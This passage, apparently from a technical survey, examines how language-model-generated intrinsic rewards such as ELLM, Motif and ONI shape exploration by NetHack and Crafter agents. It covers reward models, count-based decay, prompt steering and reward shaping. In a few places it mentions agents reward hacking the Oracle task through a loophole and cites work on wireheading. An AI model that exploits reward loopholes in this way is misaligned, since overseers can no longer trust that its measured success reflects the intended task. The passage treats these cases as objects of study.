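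In other experiments, false rewards were fairly harmless. With the alternative Crafter prompt, more than half of the rewards went to senseless goals, yet agents did about as well in pretraining as with the main prompt. In *Words as Beacons*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues (2024) found a case where false rewards may even have helped. They asked three open-weight language models to list the subgoals for grid mazes, then trained agents on subgoals with the same error rates as the models' lists. In one large maze, DeepSeek produced a fully correct list for 54% of levels, compared with 81% for Llama and 90% for Qwen, but agents trained with DeepSeek's error rate learned best. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues suspect that the wrong subgoals were often closer to the agent, so it earned small rewards along the way.

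The same paper shows that errors add up quickly in a longer task. In a maze with four subgoals, each model named about half the objects correctly, but none produced a fully correct list for more than 14 of 1,000 levels.

How much an error harms exploration depends on where it occurs. A few extra rewards for hitting grass waste some time, and many can outweigh the useful rewards. Leaving out a single step may not matter if the agent can easily find it by chance or has another way to progress. Leaving out the wood pickaxe matters more because the agent is unlikely to make one by chance, and half of the game's achievements require it.

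A stricter threshold reduces false positives but risks rejecting more real successes. *VLAW* (2026), a paper on training robots, reports that a vision-language model answered "yes" too often when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Accepting a success only when the probability of "yes" was above 0.8 removed many false positives. In Housekeep, a threshold of 0.8 would probably have removed some wrong placements, but it could also have removed correct ones, and the model was already rejecting half of the correct placements in task 3.

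### Why these tests can't show the loss of an unusual solution

The omissions so far are all things people do routinely. The tests could hardly have revealed any other kind, because they count only ordinary behaviour as success.

*Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) counts a placement as correct if more than half of the judges chose it. The study recruited 372 people online and collected ten judgements for each combination of object and room. Agreement was mostly only fair to moderate, and people differed most about things like fruit, medicine and packaged food. If four people in ten would keep the medicine on a particular shelf, an agent that puts it there is marked wrong. An agent that finds an unusual but more convenient place is also marked wrong. A language model that predicts the majority's taste more accurately will therefore always score better on this test, whatever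 else its suggestions exclude.

Hafner chose Crafter's 22 achievements as "semantically meaningful" milestones, and they follow the familiar progression of Minecraft. The score ignores everything else an agent learns. An agent that Hafner trained on the task reward for 50 million steps built bridges across lakes, sealed itself into caves at night, and dug through walls to surprise skeletons from the side. None of these behaviors is itself an achievement, so an agent that never learned them could get the same score.

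ELLM would give little reward for building a bridge. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023) notes that ELLM considers only goals that a captioner can report from a single state. Building a bridge takes a series of "place stone" actions, and ELLM rewards that goal only once per episode. Du and colleagues met the same limit in their task of planting two saplings in a row, because their captions could not describe a row. A language model could suggest a bridge or a row as a goal, but no caption would match it, so ELLM would not reward the agent for reaching it.

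*Mars* (2024) is a harder test because it changes Crafter's rules so that ordinary expectations can fail. A table might require stone, coal, iron or diamond instead of wood, so a language model that sends the agent to chop trees for a table would be following the original rules. But *Mars* mainly tests the effect of not knowing the new rules, since anyone who had read the new recipe would find it sensible to follow. Detecting the loss of an unusual solution requires a task where the best behaviour looks wrong even to someone who knows the rules.

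## Turning a language model's preferences between events into a reward

With ELLM, an agent earns a reward for a goal only after the language model has suggested or accepted it. Motif requires less of the model, which acts only as an annotator. It compares two captions, which are short texts about events in a game, and picks the one that looks like better progress. Klissarov and colleagues started from the observation that judging is often easier than generating. The model doesn't need to know which buttons the agent can press, and nobody has to write a list of goals or a program that detects success.

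The annotator first labels a large set of recorded events. A small network then learns from those labels to assign each event a number, and an agent trains with that number as its intrinsic reward.

### Collecting the preferences

The captions are the messages that NetHack prints on some screens. Klissarov and colleagues gathered them with an existing NetHack agent called Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, which contains no language model despite its name. They trained it ten times with different random seeds, for a billion steps each, to maximise the game's own score. Every 100 million steps they recorded 100 episodes, keeping only what the agent saw and not its actions or rewards. This gave them about ten million observations, from which they drew 500,000 random pairs.

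The annotator was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The prompt for each pair of messages contains instructions to recall facts about NetHack, state the goal of the game, analyse both messages and then answer 1, 2 or "None". The default prompt also includes an instruction to prefer agents that maximise the score, with killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs as examples. A program searches the reply for one of the three answers. If it can't find one, it prompts the model once more, and it drops the pair if that fails too. When both messages are identical, as in roughly 5% to 10% of pairs, the program records a tie without prompting the model.

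Klissarov and colleagues checked beforehand that the model knew the game. Llama 2 described NetHack accurately, whereas an older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, called it a first-person shooter. But knowing the game didn't always lead to sound reasoning. In one published reply, Llama 2 compares "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." It reasonably prefers the first, but explains that the staircase may lead deeper into the dungeon, when a staircase up leads the other way. Motif keeps only the model's choice, so it can't distinguish a well-reasoned choice from one that was right by luck.

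The labelling takes a lot of compute, but it happens only once, and the language model is not used afterwards. On the project's code page, Klissarov and colleagues estimate 72 GPU hours for 100,000 pairs with the largest model, so the full set would take about 360 GPU hours.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is a small network $r$ that gives each observation a score. Motif converts the scores of two observations into a probability that the annotator prefers the first:

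$P[o_1 \succ o_2] = \dfrac{e^{r(o_1)}}{e^{r(o_1)} + e^{r(o_2)}} .$

The Bradley-Terry model is a standard formula for deriving a ranking from paired comparisons. It predicts how often the annotator will choose one message over another, based only on the difference between their scores. If one message scores 1.2 and the other 0.2, the formula predicts that the annotator will choose the higher-scoring message 73% of the time.

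Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded answers. The loss for a pair, called the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first message and 1.31 if it chose the second. Training on a clear choice therefore raises the chosen message's score relative to the other's. For a tie, the loss is the average of these two losses, here 0.81. It would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if both messages had the same score, so training on ties brings the scores closer together.

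The annotator's comparisons don't record how much better one message is than another. A message that wins consistently gets a high score, even if every win is narrow. The scores therefore measure how reliably the annotator prefers an event, which can differ from how much the event helps.

To keep things simple, Klissarov and colleagues gave the reward model only the text of the message, so "The door opens." always gets the same score, regardless of the hero's health or what is behind the door. The model processes the text character by character, which lets it score messages that the annotator never saw.

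### From a score to a payment

Before an agent trains on the scores, Motif subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The intrinsic reward for a message $m$ is then

$r^{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}[r(m) \ge \epsilon] \cdot \dfrac{r(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}} .$

The term in front is 1 if the score reaches the threshold $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The episodic count $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward shrinks as a message repeats. Klissarov and colleagues used $\beta = 3$ and set $\epsilon$ to the median score.

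Suppose a message has a normalised score of 1.2 and passes the threshold. Its first appearance in an episode ($N = 1$) gives a reward of 1.2, the second gives $1.2/8 = 0.15$, and the third gives $1.2/27 \approx 0.04$. The total for the episode stays below 1.45 however many times the message repeats. In practice, Motif rewards a message about once per episode, much like ELLM's filter, and the count restarts in the next episode.

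This division was essential. When Klissarov and colleagues set $\beta = 0$, so that repeats kept their full value, the agent got stuck in endless loops. The annotator ranks messages about armour and weapons highly, which makes sense for a human player, but the agent kept returning to these objects even though it had no actions for using them in that task. Changing the threshold had much less effect.

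The count depends on the exact wording of a message. "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" are separate messages, so killing one of each gives almost twice as much reward as killing two newts, if the two messages have similar scores. But opening a door normally produces the same message each time, so the second door opened in an episode gives only an eighth as much reward as the first, even if the first led to a closet and the second leads to the rest of the level.

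The agent trains with PPO on a weighted sum of the intrinsic reward and the task reward. The intrinsic reward has a weight of 0.1. The task reward has a weight of 0.1 when the task is to maximise the score and 10 when the task reward is sparse. On a sparse task, the environment's reward of 50 adds 500 to the sum, while the first appearance of the example message adds 0.12. The intrinsic reward therefore has most of its influence before the agent finds the task reward.

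### Which messages scored highest

Klissarov and colleagues ranked messages from recordings they had set aside. These examples come from the two ends of the ranking under the default prompt:

| Among the most preferred | Among the least preferred |
|---|---|
| "The door opens." | "Unknown command 'M'." |
| "With great effort you move the boulder." | "Thump!" |
| "You descend the stairs." | "The little dog jumps, nimbly evading your kick." |
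| "You find a hidden door." | "You swap places with your kitten." |
| "You kill the cave spider!" | "You collapse under your load." |
| "It's a wall." | "A glowing potion is too hot to drink." |

Most of this would make sense to a human player. Opening doors, moving boulders and finding hidden passages all give access to more of the dungeon, and kicking one's own dog rarely helps. A few entries are harder to defend. The message "It's a wall." doesn't indicate progress, and swapping places with a kitten is harmless.

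Klissarov and colleagues also noticed that the annotator tends to prefer longer messages, and they warn that this may make the reward worse, but they don't measure the effect. The preference can't be overwhelming, since several of the top messages are only three or four words long. But NetHack often joins reports of several events into one line, as in "You hit the black naga hatchling! The black naga hatchling bites!", which is also highly preferred. A preference for length could therefore favour turns in which a lot happens, even if the hero gets bitten.

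The ranking also depends on the instruction. Compared with a prompt that stated no preference, when the prompt told the annotator to prefer combat, "Really attack the little dog?" was among the messages that rose most. When the prompt favoured descending, the message about swapping places with the kitten also rose. Klissarov and colleagues suggest the annotator took it as a sign of fast movement.

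Another agent received a reward of 1 for every message, as a test of whether the preferences mattered. It performed far worse than Motif, so the benefit doesn't come merely from rewarding the agent for making the game print text.

### Why an opening door earns a reward

Motif rewards the agent when it opens a door, even though the benefit comes later, from what is on the other side. A novelty bonus such as RND mostly rewards the agent when it sees the new room, so the learning algorithm has to work out that opening the door made this possible. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the delay grows.

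Klissarov and colleagues call this an anticipatory reward and compare it to a value function. The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards an agent can expect from then on. For example, if opening a door leads to a reward of 1 after 20 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, the state in which the door opens has a value of about 0.82. An agent normally has to learn such values from many attempts, but the annotator's preference gives it a rough version of them at the start.

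Human teachers do something similar. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) studied people who trained a simulated robot. The participants used the reward both to judge what the robot had just done and to guide its next action.

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to Motif with the same first author, provides stronger evidence for the comparison. It applied the same method to a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The learned reward rose at the key and at the door. An agent trained on it reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent that received only +1 at the goal. In three domains, the paper also compared the annotator's preferences with value functions that agents had learned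 by themselves. The preferences matched value functions from late in training, when the agents played better, more closely than early ones.

The same paper suggests why a language model can judge outcomes usefully even when it fails at choosing actions. In one test, the model saw the current observation and an action, and had to choose which of two observations would follow, one real and one random. In another, it had to identify the action that had led to a given result. It did relatively poorly at both. It could therefore rank an open door above a closed one without reliably knowing how to open it, which the agent can learn by trial and error.

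Motif differs from a true value function in that it never subtracts reward it has already given, unlike the potential-based shaping in section 2. An agent that opens a door and walks away keeps the full reward for opening it, and an agent that goes through also gets a reward for whatever it finds. As with ELLM, the added reward can therefore change which policy is best.

Some rewards come even before the door opens. With a prompt that favoured gold, two of the messages that rose most were "The door resists!" and "In what direction?", a question the game displays before it carries out certain actions. Klissarov and colleagues interpret the rise as anticipation of gold behind the door. Such anticipation is right when the usual outcome follows, but it doesn't help with a step that usually leads nowhere but that the task happens to require.

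### What each stage leaves out

Motif gives every message a score, so a useful event can't drop out just because the model failed to mention it. Events can still go unrewarded for other reasons. One is that Motif uses the game's messages as captions, and most screens carry no message, so it can't directly reward most of what happens. Walking down an unexplored corridor may produce no message. Taking a good position in a fight, such as standing in a doorway so that monsters can attack only one at a time, doesn't produce one either. Motif can reward such behaviour only through later messages that it leads to.

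The threshold then sets the lower half of the scores to zero. Klissarov and colleagues introduced it to reduce the noise that comes from training on an imperfect language model's preferences, and they accept that it also discards meaning. Kicking the kitten and a neutral event below the median both earn zero, so Motif has no strong penalties. The agent loses no reward directly by doing something the annotator ranks low, but it gives up time in which it could have earned a reward for something more sensible. This plausibility bias is mild at any single step, but over the long sequences that sparse tasks require, it can still determine which parts of the game the agent sees.

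The preference dataset also limits the method, because all the pairs come from agents that were learning to maximise the score. If, for example, none of them ever greased a bag or put a towel over its eyes (the NetHack tricks from section 1), the annotator never judged the resulting messages. The reward model would still assign those messages a reward, but it would be a guess based on their similarity to other messages.

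Klissarov and colleagues tested how much the variety of the dataset matters. They sorted the observations by the final score of the episode each one came from. In one series, they removed every pair with an observation from an episode that scored above a cut-off of 1,300, 1,000, 700 or 400 points. In another, they removed the best and worst 5%, 15%, 25% or 35% of episodes. The trained agents performed only slightly worse with cut-offs as low as 700 points, or with up to 25% removed from each end. Performance collapsed at 400 points or 35%.

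Motif therefore doesn't need recordings of good play, which helps where none exist. The tests are weaker evidence about diversity. A pair stays in the dataset only if both of its observations do, so cutting 35% from each end leaves about 9% of the pairs, or 45,000. The collapse may therefore have come from too few examples rather than too little variety. The final score is also a crude measure of variety, because two episodes with the same score can contain very different events. Every version of the dataset came from the same score-seeking agents, so none of the tests shows what a wider range of play would have added.

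The prompt also introduces a preference, because it names kills, gold and stairs. Klissarov and colleagues tried leaving out the sentence that names them, so the model had to infer what good play is. Agents trained only on the resulting reward still scored well, but they did significantly better when the sentence was included. The bias in Motif's reward therefore comes partly from the language model and partly from the researchers' instructions.

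### ONI: labelling events while the agent plays

The dataset also poses a more practical problem, because Motif needs agents trained on a task with frequent reward before it can help with a task where reward is sparse. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, point out that such a task often doesn't exist, and that this approach takes a billion extra steps in NetHack. Their system, ONI, starts without any recordings and labels the agent's own messages as it plays.

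The agent takes about 30,000 steps per second, far more than a language model can process, so ONI runs the language model on a separate machine. New messages go onto a stack, the model labels the most recent ones first, and training continues with whatever labels have arrived. Over a run of two billion steps, Llama 3.1 8B labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the observations.

Zheng and colleagues compared three ways to turn the labels into a reward:

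- **Retrieval.** The model labels each message helpful or unhelpful, and the system stores the answer in a table. A helpful message pays 1, and an unhelpful or unlabelled one pays 0.
- **Classification.** A small network learns to predict the same labels. The agent earns 1 when the predicted probability of "helpful" exceeds 0.5, so messages that resemble labelled ones can also pay.
- **Ranking.** The model compares pairs, as in Motif, and a reward model learns from the preferences during play.

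All three divide the reward by the cube of the episodic count. Retrieval and classification don't distinguish good events from very good ones, so finding a few gold pieces earns the same reward as finding hundreds. Their prompt tells the model to label only extremely helpful messages as helpful and to reject neutral and lukewarm ones. It gives "That door is closed." as an example to reject and the sound of someone counting money as an example to accept, because the sound suggests that gold is near. The instructions therefore supply part of the anticipation that Motif's annotator produced by itself.

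The paper gives two thresholds for ranking. The main text sets the threshold at 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, which would leave about 2.5% of observations with a reward if the scores followed a normal distribution. The appendix sets it at the mean, which would leave half. These thresholds would produce very different rewards, and a reader can't tell which one the results are based on.

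Over five seeds, classification matched Motif at maximising the score and at reaching the third and fourth dungeon levels, even though it started without recordings. Retrieval did nearly as well, and ranking was not clearly better than classification. Zheng and colleagues think this is because their agents see only the beginning of the game, where the same few messages keep recurring and a table can cover most of them. The finer distinctions of a ranking might matter more later in the game.

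Classification did worse than Motif only at finding the Oracle, and that comparison is hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues used the original version of the task, which they knew an agent could complete by reward hacking, and included it for completeness. Motif's code also offers a version, oracle-sober, that closes the loophole Motif's agents had found. Without results on that version, it is unclear whether ONI's agents succeeded less often because they explored less well or because they exploited the loophole less often.

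Another experiment suggests that Motif's guidance may need little judgement from a language model. Zheng and colleagues built a crude variant of ELLM that uses no such judgement. It adds up ready-made word vectors for each message and measures the sum's similarity to the sentence about score, kills, gold and stairs. This reward performed well on three tasks when divided by the episodic count, but the success rate was zero on all three without that division. They also retrained Motif with Llama 3.1 annotators of 8 and 70 billion parameters and saw no significant difference on the score or Oracle tasks, whereas the largest model had done best in the original experiments with Llama 2.

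ONI doesn't need recordings of score-seeking play, but the events it labels still depend on where the agent goes. With retrieval, a new event gives no reward until its label arrives, so a rare event may have to happen twice before the agent is rewarded for it. Ranking has a related weakness, since keeping duplicate messages gives its reward model the fewest examples of the rarest events. When Zheng and colleagues instead stored each distinct message only once, about 70,000 in all, the ranking agent failed to learn. They suspect that the reward model then had too few examples of the most common messages, especially the blank one, and scored them badly. Keeping the duplicates fixed this.

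## How agents trained on these preferences play NetHack

NetHack awards points for events such as killing a monster or reaching a new level, so an agent trained on changes in the score gets feedback fairly often. Klissarov and colleagues used this score task to compare three agents, one trained only on the score, one only on Motif's intrinsic reward, and one on both. They averaged the results over ten random seeds.

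The agent trained only on Motif's reward scored higher than the agent trained on the score itself, and the agent trained on both rewards did better still. RND and two newer novelty bonuses, NovelD and E3B, gave no significant improvement over the score alone. Klissarov and colleagues also had a language model choose the actions directly, but it made no progress. They think that much more work on the prompts might have helped.

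Klissarov and colleagues plot the scores as learning curves and give no number for how far the agent trained on Motif's reward alone beat the one trained on the score. The closest figure they give is that Motif sometimes doubled the performance of the agents that had supplied its recordings. That figure doesn't measure the gap, because it comes from experiments with both rewards and the recorded agents had trained for one billion steps, half as long as the default run in the published code.

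The result is also a little less surprising because the default prompt told the annotator to prefer agents that maximise the score, so Motif's reward already covered much of what earns points. That does not explain why this indirect version of the score worked better than the real one.

### Three styles of play

Klissarov and colleagues looked for the explanation in how the agents played:

| Reward in training | How the agent played |
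|---|---|
| Score only | Hurried down the dungeon, collecting gold on the way, and met monsters too strong for its experience level |
| Motif only | Killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and stayed alive longer |
| Both | Went down with better fighting skills, collected more gold and points, but died sooner than the Motif-only agent |

The score-only agent gets points as soon as it goes downstairs, but the danger comes later. To learn caution, it has to connect its death with a staircase it took much earlier. Motif makes this easier by rewarding the agent for fighting on the way, so the agent becomes stronger before it has any evidence that strength will matter.

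Another experiment supports this account. Klissarov and colleagues varied the weight of the score while keeping the intrinsic reward in place. The agent scored best when the two weights were about equal. As they raised the score's weight further, the agent's final score tended to fall, until it was no better than that of an agent trained on the score alone. The score-only agent probably didn't do poorly because its reward was too weak, since a stronger incentive to collect immediate points reduced the total the agent collected.

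Zheng and colleagues later ran a similar test with their system, ONI, and with Motif. They trained agents on the intrinsic reward alone and measured experience level, dungeon level, gold and the number of distinct places visited. All three versions of ONI made progress on every measure, and the classification version beat Motif on three of the four. ONI uses no recordings of score-seeking agents, so this kind of progress doesn't depend on such recordings. Two of the researchers had also worked on Motif, so the test is not fully independent. It doesn't include a score-only agent on these four measures, so it can't confirm the contrast between diving and surviving.

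### What happens to the pet

Every NetHack hero starts with a pet, usually a kitten or a little dog, which can kill monsters and pick up objects. The agent trained on the score killed its pet 99.4% of the time (± 0.63), compared with 33.4% (± 25.14) for the agent trained on Motif's reward.

Under the score reward, the agent gets points for killing its pet, and the pet can no longer kill monsters that the agent could have killed for points. Klissarov and colleagues argue that most people would spare the pet unless the game forced them to kill it, and they present the lower figure as evidence that Motif's reward captures this intuition.

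Sparing the pet gives up available points, as one would expect from plausibility bias. The Motif agent still finished with the higher score, so its longer life and better fighting must have earned it more points than it gave up. A living pet may have helped with both. Nobody has tested whether an agent that played like Motif's but also killed its pet would have scored more. The agent with both rewards would be the natural one to check, because it had Motif's guidance and could also gain points from the kill, but Klissarov and colleagues give no pet figure for it.

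Motif barely discourages harming the pet, because its threshold turns all low scores into zero. Much of the drop from 99.4% could therefore come from removing the points for killing the pet, whatever the language model prefers. The agent from section 4 that received a reward of 1 for every message could help separate this simpler explanation from an effect of the language model's preferences, but Klissarov and colleagues don't report what it did to its pet.

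If ± 25.14 is a standard deviation across seeds, as in the paper's main results, some trained agents rarely killed the pet and others killed it in more than half of their games. A third of games is also a high rate for something people supposedly avoid.

### The staircase tasks

On the staircase tasks for the third and fourth dungeon levels, agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded, and neither did agents that also had RND. Motif's agents made significant progress with the intrinsic reward alone and did better when they also had the task reward.

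In the intrinsic-only runs, the game continued after the agent reached the target level and ended only when the hero died. If reaching the stairs had ended the episode, an agent that earned its reward only from messages would have had a reason to avoid the stairs.

The evidence on novelty bonuses isn't entirely consistent. In an appendix, Klissarov and colleagues mention that some competing methods made gains on the fourth-level task when they also received the task reward, but they don't name the methods. There is stronger evidence that the task reward alone fails, since Zheng and colleagues also found this for both levels.

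On the easiest task, however, which was reaching the second level, Motif learned with less experience than the other methods, but RND had the higher success rate by the end of training. One possible reason is plausibility bias. The first staircase is often close enough to find by searching the level, which RND encourages. Motif also encourages the agent to pursue doors, monsters and useful objects, some of which may lead the hero away from the stairs or get it killed.

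But the weights make it unlikely that the agent preferred those rewards to the stairs. With both rewards, the agent would need more than 4,000 different well-liked messages to match the reward for reaching the stairs. If the bias lowered the success rate, it more likely did so by shaping the agent's habits early in training, before the agent reached the stairs reliably.

Another possible explanation is that a well-tuned bonus is enough for a task this easy. Klissarov and colleagues tried six weights for RND's bonus and used the best one. Küttler and colleagues had also found that RND helped one type of hero on this task and hurt another. The result is consistent with the bias hurting performance, but it is a single comparison on one task, and no experiment isolated the cause.

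### Good advice for a different player

On the score task, the endless loops around armour and weapons described in section 4 occurred because the annotator's recommendations did not match what the agent could do.

Looking for helmets is sensible for a human player, who puts the helmet on, becomes harder to hurt and moves on. The agent could only look for helmets, and without the episodic count it earned the full reward each time it did. The annotator's preference was already right for an ordinary player, so more knowledge of NetHack wouldn't have corrected it. The annotator would have needed information about which actions this agent had, and Motif's prompt leaves that out.

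Dividing by the episodic count ends the loop, but it doesn't make the reward for armour useful. The agent can still spend time reaching its first helmet in every game. Another remedy is to give the agent more of a human player's options. The agents in Zheng and colleagues' experiments had extra commands for eating, drinking potions, improving skills and casting spells.

### Steering the agent with the prompt

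Because the annotator's preferences depend on its instructions, a person can change the agent's behaviour by rewriting a sentence. Klissarov and colleagues tried three instructions, each naming one thing to prefer and others never to prefer. They compared the resulting agents with one whose annotator had received no such instruction, and used five seeds:

| What the annotator should prefer | What it should never prefer | Change in the target measure | 95% interval |
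|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising gold | Fighting, going down, other ways to score | +106% gold | 64% to 157% |
| Going down the dungeon | Fighting, other ways to score, any gold | +17% descents | 9% to 26% |
| Fighting monsters | Any gold, going down | +150% kills | 140% to 161% |

All three changes are in the intended direction, and the effects on gold and fighting are large. The effect on descents is smaller, perhaps because the agent already tends to explore, which leads it to new levels. Some of the messages that rose in the ranking under the instruction to descend also had little to do with going down, such as "You are lucky! Full moon tonight."

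Klissarov and colleagues report how much each agent did what its instruction favoured, but not whether it avoided what the instruction ruled out. An agent could therefore collect twice as much gold and still fight whenever it had the chance.

Zheng and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained agents toward two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing and killing without collecting gold, and measured both gold and kills. With ONI, each agent concentrated on its own goal. With the crude word-matching reward from section 4, the agents behaved almost identically. Both instructions contain words such as "gold", "monsters" and "never", and a sum of word vectors doesn't capture how the words fit together. Zheng and colleagues also gave ONI some extra help by changing the labels of the worked examples in its prompt to suit each goal.

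The combat instruction had an unwanted effect in Motif. Attacking the pet was among the least encouraged events under the default prompt, but this instruction raised the ranking of "Really attack the little dog?", the question the game displays before the hero attacks its own pet. Because Motif attaches the reward to the message, an agent could earn it as soon as the question appeared, before confirming the attack. Klissarov and colleagues attribute the change to the instruction's wording, which prescribes combat without limiting the targets.

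Other messages that rose in the ranking included "The giant rat bites!" and "The jackal bites!" These appear when the hero is hurt in combat, but a person who wanted an agent to fight well would be unlikely to reward it for being bitten. The prompt that raised kills by 150% also removed one of the preferences that Klissarov and colleagues had used as evidence of human-like play. They don't report whether the agents attacked more pets or took more damage, and the higher rankings alone don't show that this happened.

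### What "human-aligned" rests on

According to the Motif paper's summary, the method "mostly generates intuitive human-aligned behaviors". This claim matters for the oracle task (section 7) as well as the score task, because D'Oro's account of the oracle task in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* is based on two rewards that each produce aligned behaviour when an agent optimises them separately.

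Klissarov and colleagues support the claim with the agents' survival-oriented play, their lower rate of pet killing, and how sensible the most preferred messages look. They judge each of these by their own view of what a person would do. They didn't record people playing the same tasks or ask players to judge the agents' games. They mention that recordings of people playing video games are often easy to obtain and cite a large NetHack dataset from 2022, but they don't compare their agents with it.

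The survival style is evidence that the agent plays more carefully than the score-only agent, but a good player wouldn't always choose careful play. A hero who lives a long time near the entrance makes little progress toward the amulet at the bottom of the dungeon. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains language-model agents on the same score reward and also reports a separate measure of progress from the BALROG benchmark. Such a measure can reveal an agent that collects points without getting much further in the game, but it doesn't reveal whether the agent plays like a person.

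Anyone comparing these agents with recorded human games would first have to choose which players to include, since an agent could play like a cautious beginner but very differently from an expert. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a player often needs years to win NetHack for the first time, even with the players' wiki. Beginners and experts probably differ in how soon they go downstairs, what they pick up and how they treat the pet.

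The games would also have to match. The recordings should cover the same type of hero and the same early part of the dungeon, because the agents rarely get past it. The players should have the same aim as the agents, since someone trying to win may ignore points that an agent trained toward a high score would collect. Ideally, they should also have the same commands. Klissarov and colleagues' agents couldn't use armour, and when they ate from their pack, a special command picked the item at random. People playing under those restrictions might well change their habits.

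With matched games, one could count how often people kill their pets, how experienced their heroes are when they first go down each staircase, and how they divide their time between fighting and exploring. The spread among people would matter as much as the average, because an agent can match an average that few players come near. Taking the same measurements on the score-only agent, and on an agent rewarded equally for every message, would show how much closer to human play the language model's preferences had brought the agent.

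## When a reward for plausible steps helps and when it hides the solution

Rewarding sensible steps helped on NetHack's deeper staircases because sensible play leads down to them. On another task, the same kind of reward can keep the agent from learning the solution. The added reward may change which policy is best, so that even a perfectly trained agent would do something other than the task. Or the best policy may stay the same, but the agent becomes so unlikely to try it that training ends before it does. More training could help only in the second case, and it may take impractically long.

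### Added rewards that cancel out

Potential-based shaping (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the technique behind the progress rewards in section 2, keeps the added reward from changing the agent's objective. For each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, it adds $\gamma \, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the task reward, where the potential $\Phi$ gives each state a number.

Suppose an agent opens a door, enters a room, and then the episode ends. The potentials (invented here) are 0 at the start, 5 at the open door, 8 in the room and 0 at the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the three payments are 4.95, 2.92 and −8. Discounted to the start of the episode, they add up to

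$4.95 + 0.99 \times 2.92 - 0.9801 \times 8 = 0 .$

The same thing happens with any other potentials. Each state's potential is added to the sum when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. The $\gamma$ in the formula makes the two amounts equal after discounting, so they cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, so the best policy stays the same.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that an added reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment. Because ELLM and Motif let the agent keep what it earns for a goal or a message, their formulas alone can't rule out such a change in Crafter or NetHack, though the proof doesn't show that one occurs there.

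Motif could meet the condition if $\Phi$ were the total of the message rewards collected so far in the episode. A new message would raise the potential and reward the agent, but the agent would lose the whole total at the end of the episode. It would then gain no net reward from opening a door that led nowhere.

Klissarov and colleagues cite this theory when they compare Motif's reward to a value function. If the potential were a perfect value function, the best action in each state would receive an average shaped reward of exactly 0 and every worse action would receive less, so the agent would only have to look one step ahead. But this works only because shaping subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves, so accurate judgements from Motif's annotator wouldn't guarantee this result by themselves.

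Another way to restore the original objective is to reduce the added reward over time. Caron and colleagues multiply this reward by a scaling factor that the designer can lower during training. They also prove that bonuses based on information gain shrink to zero on their own once the agent is sufficiently certain about its environment. By contrast, the score a language model gives an open door doesn't change as the agent gains experience, and Motif keeps the weight on its added reward fixed. Lowering the weight would correct the objective late in training, but by then the agent may have settled into behavior that never leads to the task reward.

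### One success against thousands of messages

How much a missing guarantee matters depends on the sizes of the two rewards. With Motif's weights for sparse tasks, one success adds 500 to the agent's total and the example message from section 4 adds 0.12, so one success adds as much as about 4,200 such messages.

This comparison leaves out delay. Klissarov and colleagues don't list their discount factor, and the training command on their code page doesn't set one. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) later retrained Motif agents with $\gamma = 0.99$, which is a reasonable stand-in, though other values are possible. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) tried 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 when tuning their own NetHack agents.

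The table shows how many of the example messages, received immediately, would equal one later success:

| Steps until success | Messages it is worth at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Messages it is worth at $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,167 | 4,167 |
| 100 | 1,525 | 3,770 |
| 500 | 27 | 2,527 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1,532 |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | 28 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a success more than about 830 steps away is worth less than the reward for a single message now. At $\gamma = 0.999$, this threshold is about 8,300 steps.

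An agent can usually collect the message and still go on to succeed, but the detour delays that success. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a ten-step detour reduces the present value of a later success by almost 10%. If success is 100 steps away, the agent loses 17.5, far more than the 0.12 it gains from the message. Once success is more than about 600 steps away, the loss is smaller than the gain. If such detours keep the agent that far from the goal, the next detour is worth taking for the same reason.

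The added reward is therefore unlikely to change the best policy when success is close, but it may well do so at the start of a long task. The agent would have little guidance there without it, because a success 1,000 steps away is worth only 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Rewards along the way help if they lead toward the goal, but if they lead elsewhere, the discounted success reward is too small to outweigh them.

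The 500 also depends on the set-up. The published command sets no limit on reward size, but a default limit in the underlying software would reduce the ratio. In ONI, Zheng and colleagues kept the weight of 10 for the task reward but gave the intrinsic reward a weight of 0.4 with classification and 0.5 with retrieval on sparse tasks. Helpful messages earn 1 in both versions, so if success again earns 50, it is worth only 1,250 or 1,000 first-time messages. Zheng and colleagues chose these larger weights because they improved performance on the sparse tasks, where a stronger pull toward events that the language model considered helpful was an advantage.

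### When the best policy for a bonus explores badly

These calculations apply to an agent that has already succeeded at least once. Before that, it has only the intrinsic reward to learn from, and even an agent that maximised this reward perfectly might learn less than it could.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that this can happen with several standard bonuses. Their example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup the agent chooses between two permanent modes. Inspection tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches the display off. Play keeps the display on, showing random colours and a digit the agent can control, but doesn't tell the agent whether the alarm will ever ring. The agent observes the alarm itself in both modes.

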